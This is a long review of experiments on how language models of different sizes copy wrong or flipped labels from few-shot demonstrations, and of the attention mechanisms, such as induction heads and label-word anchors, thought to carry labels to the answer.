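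Comparing the gap between each model's two accuracies would be better in principle, because the gap equals c and so estimates copying directly. If the gap shrinks with size, larger models copy less. The estimate needs the same assumptions as before, and it doesn't explain why a correct label lowered the accuracy of the two chat models. Zhao and colleagues compare the accuracies rather than the gaps.

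They looked for a cause in one prompt about colours, in which an apple is red, a lime is green and a grape is purple, and the model has to give the colour of a lime. They measured PIR for the word "color" at the lime's label in Llama-2-7B. When they changed that label from "green" to "gold", the PIR fell from a peak of about 0.5. At layer 20, the final position also gave "gold" more attention than any other label. They argue that the wrong label conveys less about the task and more about its own meaning, and that this pulls the answer towards that label.

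A single prompt is weak support for this, and "gold" is an awkward choice because it is a metal as well as a colour, and the dataset lists gold as an object whose colour is gold. Another wrong colour, such as blue, might not have lowered the PIR as much. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that larger models resist because they stay more confident about the task at the wrong label. They infer this from the accuracies. Every PIR chart in the paper comes from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so none compares sizes.

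### When nothing in the prompt is similar

Without similar demonstrations, the results on the recognised tasks were much as Min and colleagues would have predicted. Random labels made little difference with six demonstrations. One demonstration worked considerably better than an instruction alone, and adding more helped only slightly. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that each label conveys roughly the same information about what the task is, so most of the benefit comes from the first.

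The models did badly on tasks they did not recognise. To find out how models choose a label in such cases, the researchers built prompts with one demonstration for each label and checked by hand that none resembled the test input. An instruction limited the answers to the permitted labels without explaining the task. Almost every model strongly preferred the first label in the prompt. The researchers repeated the test with six of the models on Reuters-21578, a collection of news articles, using eight topics as labels. The first label accounted for between 25 and 46 percent of predictions, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if position made no difference.

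They link the preference to attention sinks, the tendency of models to give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text. That may be right, but it doesn't fully explain the results. None of the six models ever gave the seventh or eighth label on Reuters, which is odd because the preference otherwise fades gradually and GPT-J gave the sixth label 23 percent of the time. *Calibrate Before Use* had found the opposite preference in GPT-3, for labels near the end. The preference also shows no clear trend with size, since it was strongest in Llama-2-7B and weakest in the 13-billion-parameter chat model. In a copying test, a model could give the label of a planted example at the top of the prompt simply because that example came first.

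### Adding an instruction

The simplest way to help a model recognise a task is to describe it. In one TREC prompt given to Llama-2-7B-chat, the word "question" had a PIR of nearly zero at the label "Human". After Zhao and colleagues added an instruction, its PIR rose to 0.083, or twelfth place in the vocabulary. They took this to mean that the model partly recognised the task. But the instruction tells the model to classify "each given question", so the word may have ranked higher because it was now in the prompt.

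Accuracy is better evidence that instructions help. On TREC and EmoContext, all eight models did better with an instruction and one demonstration than with the demonstration alone. The Reuters results are more mixed (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Model | Instruction only | One demonstration | Instruction and one demonstration | Twelve demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 14.0 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 23.8 |
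| GPT-J | 18.0 | 3.3 | 38.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 66.0 | 3.3 | 48.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 27.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 76.0 | 4.0 | 35.0 | 84.7 |

Adding an instruction to a single demonstration always helped. Adding a demonstration to an instruction helped the base models but hurt both chat models, and the larger one's score fell from 76 to 35 percent. Copying would lower scores, because one demonstration shows only one of the eight labels and that label is usually wrong for the new input. The scores don't show whether the models copied.

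Zhao and colleagues say that more demonstrations improve results because one of them is more likely to be similar to the test input. This seems too weak to explain the whole improvement. Llama-2-13B went from 11 percent with eight demonstrations to 84 percent with twelve, and four extra articles could hardly have raised the chance of a close match that much. More demonstrations also show the model more of the permitted labels.

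The instruction experiments don't test copying from a planted example. If the account is right, describing the task in a TREC prompt should make large models copy the planted wrong label less, or stop copying it. This would be a much cleaner test than comparing TREC with capitals, because the models, questions and wrong labels would stay the same, and only whether the models recognize the task would change.

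### Translation

The four cases are about classification, where the answer is one of a few labels. Zhao and colleagues propose extending them to writing whole sentences by treating each word of the output as a separate small classification task. One word in each demonstration's answer then serves as the label.

Their only example translates short Chinese sentences into English. The demonstrations end with "They watch TV", and the model must then write a sentence about a man reading. Just before it writes "He", the word "subject" ranks highest at "They". Before the verb, "verb" ranks highest at "watch", and before the last word, "object" ranks highest at "TV". So the word that acts as the label seems to shift from "They" to "watch" to "TV" as the model writes.

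The rankings are very low, though. Judging by the scales of the charts, the best positions are roughly 250th for "subject", 50th for "verb" and 140th for "object". On TREC, a PIR near zero meant that the model had not recognised the task. The comparison here is more forgiving because it is between the words of one sentence, but it comes from one prompt and one model, and involves no wrong translation for the model to copy. It is an interesting idea about how the account might extend to longer answers, but it is not evidence about copying in them.

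### How strong is the evidence on size?

The main result is that copying increases with model size on TREC and EmoContext, but size may not be the only cause. Only five of the eight models are base models, and the three largest of those are also newer than the two smallest. GPT2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021, and Llama 2 and Falcon from 2023. Their training also differs. The only comparisons within a family are between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, as base models and as chat models. Anything Falcon-40B does differently could come from its size or from other differences between Falcon and the other model families.

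Zhao and colleagues' scoring method may account for some of the growth. They took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the model's answer, whereas many experiments compare only the permitted labels. A model that answered with an unrelated word would therefore count as not copying, and weak models probably do this more often. On Reuters, all six models scored between 2 and 4 percent with one demonstration, well below the 12.5 percent that random guessing among eight equally common labels would give, so many of their answers were probably not labels. With twelve demonstrations, the number used in the copying test, GPT2-XL reached only 24 percent. Larger models may therefore have copied more partly because they were better at answering with a label.

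Zhao and colleagues hypothesize instead that larger models are better at identifying similar examples and so attend more to them, but they don't test this. The hypothesis fits this experiment poorly because the planted example repeats the test input word for word, and an exact repetition is easy to identify. Being better at identifying similar examples would matter much more with paraphrases, which the main experiments don't include.

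Their test with letters as labels did include paraphrases. It also resembled the case in which they found that copying increased with model size, because the prompts contained similar demonstrations and the meaningless labels hid the task. The models ranged from GPT2-Medium, with 355 million parameters, to Llama-3-8B. Larger models were more likely to answer with something other than the three letters, apparently because they were continuing a pattern in the labels. The prompts were unusual, so this doesn't directly contradict the main result, but it shows that larger models don't always copy more when the task is obscure.

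Recognition may not explain the contrast between recognised and unrecognised tasks, because the two groups of datasets also differ in difficulty, the number of demonstrations, the number of possible labels and the measure that Zhao and colleagues applied. A model can have a strong prediction of its own for the capital of Germany, which competes with a wrong label in the demonstrations. On TREC, its own prediction may be weak even if it has learned what the labels mean. The results would look much the same if models copied whenever their own prediction was weak, whether or not they recognised the task.

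*Z-ICL* also seems to conflict with the claim that larger models resist copying on recognised tasks. It used sentiment classification, which Zhao and colleagues count as a recognised task, and the larger of its two models copied more. The channel method or the choice of models could explain the difference, so neither experiment is conclusive.

The best-supported finding covers only two datasets, whose labels revealed little about the task. On these, models from 2019 to 2023 often copied a wrong label from an identical example, and the largest did so nearly every time. It is much less certain that their size was the reason. Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found that some that copied were larger than some that didn't.

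*Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* (Shi, 2023) offers a rival explanation for why size might matter. It analyses a network with a single attention layer trained on simple regression problems, and measures the network's size by the rank of two matrices in that layer, which is roughly the number of independent features the layer can compare. Larger networks were more easily distracted by noise in the prompt than smaller ones. On this view, larger models follow wrong labels because they respond to more of what is in the prompt, including its errors, and they don't need any special skill at finding similar examples. Experiments with Llama models agreed with the analysis. But if distraction were the whole explanation, larger models should also have followed wrong labels more often on capitals and colours, and Zhao and colleagues found the reverse.

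## Other experiments on model size and wrong labels

Several other experiments compare how models of different sizes respond to wrong labels, and their results seem to conflict. Larger models tend to follow the labels in a prompt more when all of them are wrong in the same way, but more capable models tend to follow a wrong label less when the other labels are correct. Few of these experiments measure copying directly, so their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

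### Flipping every label

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and its later InstructGPT and Codex models, and Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. They used six tasks with two labels each, such as classifying film-review sentiment, duplicate questions and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label, and the researchers flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all.

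Answers were always scored against the true labels. A model that ignores the demonstrations therefore keeps its usual accuracy when every demonstration label is wrong, while a model that has fully learned the swap drops as far below 50 percent as it normally scores above it, for example from 80 percent to 20 percent.

With flipped labels, the accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often never dropped below 50 percent, while that of large models dropped well below it. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the most capable InstructGPT model in the study, fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with flipped ones. If the model either follows the flipped labels or ignores them, and is otherwise as accurate as before, it followed them about 84 percent of the time.

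These numbers are weaker evidence that size is the cause than they first appear. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed an order. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about 50 percent, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues then counted all the GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes the claim that only large models follow flipped labels partly circular. The PaLM models are a better test, since they have the same training data and differ only in size (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more, and the lowest accuracy of any PaLM model was 31 percent.

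Label copying probably explains little of this result. Wei and colleagues didn't choose demonstrations for their similarity to the test input, so close matches would have been rare. Copying from the nearest demonstration also pushes accuracy below 50 percent only if that demonstration usually belongs to the same class as the test input. In the earlier experiment with retrieved film reviews, a vote among neighbours chosen by a general-purpose encoder was right only half the time. A model whose answers match the flipped labels 77.5 percent of the time has most likely learned the swap itself.

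Shi repeated the test with 16 demonstrations per prompt and again found that flipped labels affected larger models more.

### Labels without meaning

In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, so that "negative" became "foo" and "positive" became "bar". To answer correctly, a model has to learn from the demonstrations which word goes with which class. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B scored close to chance, while PaLM-540B did far better. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations.

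This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that copying increased with model size on unrecognised tasks, because meaningless labels also make a task harder to recognise. But in this experiment, following the labels is correct. The experiment shows that larger models learn more from the labels in a prompt, which could make them either more or less likely to be misled by one wrong label.

Instruction tuning helped PaLM-8B learn from the demonstrations. With meaningless labels, the tuned version, Flan-PaLM-8B, scored 9.6 percentage points higher than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Yet no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below random guessing when all the labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning strengthens the use of prior knowledge more than it strengthens learning from labels. This can't be true of every kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned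 and followed flipped labels more than any PaLM model did.

### Randomising the labels

Unlike flipped labels, random labels follow no rule that a model can learn. If a larger model does worse with random labels, these uninformative labels must be influencing its predictions.

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on newer models. They added demonstrations until the prompt was full and recorded the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. It can reveal a loss of confidence even when the model's answers stay the same. The table shows how much it fell when random labels replaced correct ones:

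| Task | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 2, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQP (do two medical questions mean the same?) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Hate speech | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Financial news sentiment | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A fall of 0.29 means the typical probability of the correct label drops by about a quarter, and a fall of 0.03 means it drops by about 3 percent.

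The MQP row is the least informative, despite having the most striking increase, because the two smaller models barely beat guessing on this task even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. On film reviews, where all three models do well, the losses are much closer together. All three Llama 2 models did at least slightly worse with random labels on all nine tasks in the study, and the largest usually lost the most. Kossen and colleagues expect labels to matter more as models improve. They also think Min and colleagues underestimated the effect of random labels because they looked only at accuracy-type scores, used only 16 demonstrations and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

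The problem of having more to lose is even clearer in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave three models 16 demonstrations on six classification tasks and compared correct labels with labels that were all wrong. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

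| Model | All labels correct | All labels wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 37.9 | 29.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels. GPT-J, the largest model, did have the biggest drop in score, but the middle model had the smallest. With wrong labels, GPT-J scored exactly the same as GPT2-Large. Its score dropped more only because it was higher with correct labels, which could mean either that GPT-J relies more on labels or that it is better at the tasks.

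### Can flipped labels overcome prior knowledge?

Kossen and colleagues also flipped all the labels but, unlike Wei and colleagues, concluded that demonstrations can't fully overcome prior knowledge. Their models learned to predict the flipped labels much better than chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels. Adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap in certainty. Telling the models about the flipped labels helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained enough demonstrations.

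The study measured certainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over several labels. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 0.48 for the 13-billion one and 0.17 for the 70-billion one, so the largest model came closest to treating the flipped labels as normal. On news topics, the increase grew with model size, from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00, so size alone doesn't predict how completely a model accepts flipped labels.

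The dispute is partly about what it means to override prior knowledge. Wei and colleagues counted a model as successful if most of its answers matched the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues also wanted the model to become as confident with flipped labels as it is with ordinary ones, so a model could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

Wei and colleagues wrote that small models don't change their predictions when the labels are flipped. Kossen and colleagues disagree more directly here, saying that their own results don't support this. A later experiment supports Kossen and colleagues. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.4 percent on film reviews without demonstrations, 92.5 percent with eight correctly labelled ones and 47.4 percent with eight flipped ones. A single flipped demonstration lowered its accuracy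 by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. So a fairly small model can respond strongly to flipped labels, though it needs several of them, and here its accuracy fell only to about chance.

That paper also reports that its models never overrode the meaning of a label. The count had to be zero, because the paper counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which are always different.

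Other recent work also found that flipped labels are hard to learn in context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning did very badly on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" swapped, but further training on the swapped answers worked much better.

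### Repetitive Algebra

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entries, including Repetitive Algebra. Each prompt has a series of simple equations with the same answer, such as 39, followed by one with a different answer, such as 35. The model then has to choose between these two numbers for a final question, whose answer is 39 again.

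A model gets the question wrong if it copies the latest answer and right if it copies the most common one. Larger models in some families showed what McKenzie and colleagues call a surprisingly strong recency bias, but the overall pattern was very mixed. Accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models but rose in PaLM, and GPT-4 got almost everything right.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, give the figures for PaLM:

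| PaLM model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 22.0% |
| 8 billion | 39.9% |
| 62 billion | 44.6% |
| 540 billion | 90.6% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the three smaller models preferred the latest answer and the largest had mostly stopped doing so.

The task can't show that larger models copy more from similar demonstrations, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that they copy more from their prompts. All the answers in the prompt are correct. In the published example, one of the earlier equations is identical to the final question except for the letter for the unknown. Its answer is 39, so copying from this most similar demonstration would give the right answer. PaLM-540B may have copied that answer, solved the equation, or chosen the most common answer.

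### A wrong label on a repeated input

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also puts an identical example in the prompt, here to find mistakes in datasets where people have labeled emotional or moral language. The method, Label-in-a-Haystack, starts the prompt with the text to be classified and its existing label, followed by other demonstrations. The instruction asks the model to classify the text and doesn't mention copying. If the model gives a different label, the original may be wrong.

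To check the method, they replaced the planted label with a random one. The main tests used tweets, Reddit comments and other short texts, many with several labels each, such as "anger" and "disgust". They scored copying by the overlap between the model's labels and the planted ones (the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either). The models were chat and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, each in a small and a 70-billion-parameter size, plus several of OpenAI's GPT models. Prompts had between 5 and 75 demonstrations.

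On the tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B reproduced random labels far less than correct ones. Their answers were closer to the true labels than to the random ones, even though the prompt contained only the random ones. Smaller and less capable models copied both correct and random labels more. GPT-4o mini reproduced more of the random labels on the Reddit comments than on the tweets. Moving the planted example from the top to the end of a prompt with 15 tweet demonstrations made little difference, so its position at the top doesn't explain the results.

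Capable models copied most correct labels. With 25 demonstrations from the tweets, GPT-4o mini's F1 score for reproducing the existing labels ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 across the 11 emotions. So these models used the planted example at least some of the time.

Human judgments help to show whether the models had good reasons for rejecting a label. Chochlakis and colleagues asked six colleagues whether the original labels on some of the tweets were reasonable:

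| Model | Reasonable among labels the model copied | Reasonable among labels it didn't copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The two GPT-4 models mostly rejected labels that people also found unreasonable. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B were much less discriminating. A model can therefore copy labels less often without being good at judging which labels are reasonable.

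Chochlakis and colleagues compared how much the copy score dropped in models of different sizes when random labels replaced correct ones. The drop was usually larger in larger models of the same family, except in Llama 2, where it was sometimes smaller. They suggest a U-shaped trend in which the drop first shrinks as weak models get better at following instructions, then grows again as models get larger and their prior knowledge influences their answers more.

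The second half of this explanation is plausible, but the first half is odd. The instruction was to do the task, so a model that follows it better should copy random labels less. Two model sizes per Llama family are also too few to establish a U-shape.

The drop is also a poor measure of copying. Suppose a model copies on a share c of inputs, and on the rest matches a correct label with probability a and a random one with probability e. The drop is then (1 − c)(a − e). If c is one half and e is 0.1, raising a from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the drop from 0.15 to 0.35 with no change in copying. The scores for random labels alone are better evidence. Small models scored higher there too, so the claim that capable models copy fewer bad labels doesn't depend on the drop.

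Larger models also seem less affected by other distractions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models lost less accuracy when given irrelevant or misleading text, though the results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were nearly identical.

### "Example:" and "Instruction:"

How a prompt presents a wrong answer can matter more than which model is used. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) added a false statement such as "The answer is (B)" to prompts for 500 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. They varied only the word before the statement and counted how often the model gave that wrong answer.

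| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Adopted with no word in front | Adopted after "Instruction:" | Adopted after "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

Some of these matches are ordinary mistakes. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, Qwen would choose the false answer about 6 percent of the time without seeing the statement, only slightly less than its 7.8 percent after "Example:". For GPT-5.5, ordinary mistakes would account for less than 2 percent, so the statement still sometimes misled it.

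How often models adopted the bare statement shows no clear trend with capability. GPT-5.5 answers nearly three times as many questions correctly as Llama-3-8B, yet the two adopted it almost equally often. A one-word difference in wording changed GPT-5.5's adoption rate by 84 points.

The statement in this experiment directly answers the question, while a demonstration shows a different input with its own label. Many few-shot prompts also don't contain the word "example". The experiment therefore doesn't show that models discount demonstrations because they are examples. A test with arithmetic problems is a little closer to a planted demonstration. When the prompt contained a misleading earlier solution, GPT-5.5 never adopted its answer, presumably because it could work out the right one.

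### Do the results conflict?

To learn a consistent label swap from 32 demonstrations, a model must find the pattern in the labels. When only one label is wrong, the same ability helps the model avoid copying it, because the pattern in the other labels supports the correct answer.

A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a model adds up evidence for the correct answer and gives that answer if the total is positive. Prior knowledge counts for 2 points in a small model and 4 in a large one. Each demonstration that follows a common rule moves the total by 0.05 points in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, and a wrong label on an identical input subtracts 3 points in both.

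| Prompt | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 flipped demonstrations | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, correct answer | 4 − 6.4 = −2.4, flipped answer |
| One planted wrong label and 15 correct demonstrations | 2 + 0.75 − 3 = −0.25, copied answer | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, correct answer |

The large model follows the labels more than the small model does in the first prompt and less in the second, though the identical example influences both models equally. Neither experiment alone would show whether large models are more prone to copying.

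Results from the PaLM family suggest that larger models are not simply more likely to follow their prompts. In another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example setting π to 462, and the model must give its first digit. PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5 percent at 1 billion parameters to 44.1 percent at 540 billion, so larger models followed the redefinition less often. With one worked demonstration added, accuracy was between 64.8 and 69.1 percent at every size. Larger PaLM models were therefore less likely to follow a single unusual statement but more likely to follow 32 flipped demonstrations. The two tasks are very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

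Consistency among the labels also matters when they teach no useful rule. Liu gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat" and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was between 0 and 12 percent at every size. When one of the eight labels was "dog", Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0 to 42 percent.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. Shi's analysis predicts that larger models are more easily distracted by noise. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) derives greater robustness for larger models, but under a shift in the tasks rather than wrong labels in the prompt.

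One conflict remains, between two results on TREC, the question-classification dataset. Zhao and colleagues planted a single wrong label among otherwise ordinary demonstrations, and the largest models copied it almost every time. Chochlakis and colleagues also tried a random planted label, but the answers were much closer to the true labels than to the planted ones.

One obvious difference is that Chochlakis and colleagues told the models what to do, while Zhao and colleagues used neutral wording that hid the task. If describing the task reduced copying, this supports the view that models copy mainly when they don't recognise the task. However, Chochlakis and colleagues also used newer models, all tuned to follow instructions, while Zhao and colleagues mostly used older or untuned ones. Either difference could explain the result, which is another reason to test the same models with and without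 an instruction.

The experiments differ as much in what they measured as in what they found:

| Study | What was wrong in the prompt | Quantity measured | Change with size or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Every label flipped | Accuracy against the true labels | Falls further in larger models |
| Wei and colleagues | Nothing, but the labels had no meaning | Accuracy under the new labels | Rises |
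| Kossen and colleagues | Random labels | Loss in log-likelihood | Often greater, but not steadily |
| Kossen and colleagues | Every label flipped | Increase in entropy | Smaller on film reviews, greater on news |
| Wang and colleagues | Every label wrong | Loss in F1 score | Greatest in the largest model, but not steady |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Nothing, but the latest answer was misleading | Accuracy | Rises in some families and falls in others |
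| Liu | The same misleading label on every demonstration | Accuracy | Near zero at every size |
| Chochlakis and colleagues | A random label on a copy of the test input | Overlap with the planted label | Usually falls |
| Zhu and colleagues | One false statement of the answer | Share of answers that adopt it | No clear trend |

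## How a label gets from a similar example to the answer

The experiments described so far change the labels in a prompt and record the model's answers, so they don't show how a wrong label from the middle of the prompt becomes the answer at the end. Researchers have worked out much of this process by measuring and altering activity inside language models. Roughly, the model first attaches each label to the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, it compares the test input with those sentences and copies the labels of the ones that match.

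### Induction heads

Attention heads do most of the copying from a similar example to the answer. At each position in the text, a head computes a query. Every earlier token has a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which determines what the head copies from it. Queries, keys and values are all lists of numbers. A token whose key fits the query gets a large weight, and the weights sum to 1. The head adds up the tokens' values in proportion to their weights and passes the result on to later layers.

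An induction head uses this to continue a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the token after it. "Sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before it.
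2. In a later layer, the induction head matches the second "cat" with that record. It attends to "sat" and makes it more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with random ones. A model can't learn from training how a random sequence continues. If the sequence occurs twice and a head predicts how the second copy continues, the head must be taking the continuation from the first.

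A planted identical example creates this kind of repetition, because the test input occurs twice and a label follows the first occurrence. Copying from a demonstration that is only similar requires a looser match. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads, or circuits like them, also do this "fuzzy" matching, and that fuzzy matching accounts for most in-context learning in large models. When they disabled induction heads in small models, in-context learning got much worse. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

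*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on slightly larger models. With all their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still did better than chance, so it probably had some other way to learn the sequences.

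Few-shot prompts also differ from the cat sentence in that the same arrow comes before every label, so a head that matched only the previous token would match all the labels equally well. To favor one label over another, the head needs information about which sentence each label followed.

### Label tokens as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification datasets. They propose that label tokens gather information about their demonstrations in early layers, and that the last position in the prompt draws on the label tokens in later layers.

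To test the first half of this hypothesis, they stopped the label tokens from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but blocking it in the last five made little difference. Isolating randomly chosen non-label tokens also had little effect. To test the second half, they measured how well the last position's attention to each label token predicted the model's answer. In later layers the score approached 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This strong correlation doesn't prove that the attention causes the answer.

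In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) found a similar route in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their route starts with an extra step, in which the token just before a label, such as a colon or an arrow, collects a summary of the input. The label token then copies that summary.

They also replaced correct labels with wrong ones and found that the heads attached the input to its label almost exactly as before. If a glowing review is labelled "negative", the model stores that label with its summary of the review as readily as it would store "positive". Anything that later matches the review will then bring up "negative" as a possible answer.

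Inside the label token, the parts of the summary that agreed with the label's meaning became stronger and the parts that disagreed became weaker. Cho, Kato and colleagues think this partial safeguard makes models more tolerant of label noise. They also suggest that larger models might tolerate noise less because their hidden states are longer, so the label's meaning and the summary overlap less and interfere with each other less. They infer this from other work and don't compare the safeguard across model sizes.

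Gao and Gao separated the effects of a label token's key and value by making pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and transferring activations from one prompt's run into the other's. The effect on the answer passed through the values when they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, and through the keys when they replaced a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the sentence's class into the label token, and about ninety in the upper layers match it against the class of the test input. About two dozen other heads lower the model's preference for the most recent label, which largely offsets the matching heads' recency bias.

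Matching also depends on labels being repeated in the prompt. The model retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time with one demonstration per class and 96 percent of the time with six. The model could still retrieve a label that occurred once if other labels occurred more than once, so a planted example's label doesn't need to be repeated.

When Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence with a different one from the same class, the margin between the two labels changed by only 0.08. This result is harder to explain as copying from similar demonstrations, because little about the sentence mattered besides its class. On this evidence, the heads retrieve the labels of all demonstrations in the matching class, whether or not any of them closely resembles the test input. However, the experiment swapped one ordinary sentence for another, so it doesn't show what effect a near-duplicate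 of the test input would have.

### The similarity-weighted vote

A simple formula shows how this kind of matching can turn into copying. Suppose each demonstration votes for its own label. If sᵢ is the similarity of demonstration i to the test input, its share of the vote is

wᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / (exp(βs₁) + exp(βs₂) + … + exp(βsₖ)).

The predicted label is the one with the largest total share. Attention weights have the same form, and Wang and colleagues use this form to treat attention to the label words as a classifier. β controls how strongly the vote is weighted towards similar demonstrations. At β = 0, every demonstration counts equally, so this is a majority vote. As β grows, the vote approaches the one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

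In an example with invented numbers, a prompt has 12 demonstrations. One is identical to the test input (similarity 1), and the other eleven are loosely related to it (similarity 0.3).

| β | Share of the identical demonstration | Share of each of the others | How many of the others it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 6.6% | 4 |
| 4 | 60% | 3.6% | 16 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.4% | 270 |

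At β = 8, the model would copy the identical demonstration's label whatever labels the others carried. At β = 2, with two possible labels, the planted label would lose if at least eight of the other eleven demonstrations carried the other label, and win otherwise. With six labels, as on TREC, there would be only about two demonstrations for each, so four votes would usually be enough for the planted label to win. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found so much copying on TREC, regardless of whether the models recognised the task.

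Gao and Gao's measurements give a rough idea of how sharp real heads are. In prompts with six classes and two demonstrations of each, their sharpest heads gave about 45 percent of their attention to the two labels of the matching class. If the rest had all gone to the other ten labels, each matching label would have received about four times as much attention as each of the others, which is the ratio at β = 2 in the table. The true ratio is probably higher, since some attention goes to other tokens. But these heads were matching classes, and most heads were much less selective.

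Zhao and colleagues suggested that larger models match more sharply, but their attention measurements came from one prompt and one model. Gao and Gao tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They removed heads one at a time and added up the losses in margin from those that helped retrieve labels. The total rose from 2.1 in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest, but the share of the margin that depended on the single most important head fell from 22 to 15 percent. The larger models had more retrieval in total, spread over more heads, which doesn't show that any head had become more selective.

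More retrieval could increase copying even if β stayed the same, because the vote competes with the model's prior knowledge. Gao and Gao observed this competition directly with flipped labels. The smallest model favored the flipped and true labels almost equally, while the largest clearly favored the flipped one. The influence of the words' ordinary meaning also grew with model size, but more slowly than the influence of the demonstrations.

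### Why a larger network might respond more to noise

Shi's theory that larger models are more easily distracted by noise covers two simplified settings, each with its own stand-in for model size.

In the first setting, each input is a list of numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from task to task, so the network must infer them from the examples in its prompt. The network has one layer with one attention head. Its attention is linear, without the exponentials of the vote formula, so a label's influence is proportional to how well its input matches the test input. Model size here means the rank r, the number of independent directions in which the head can compare two inputs.

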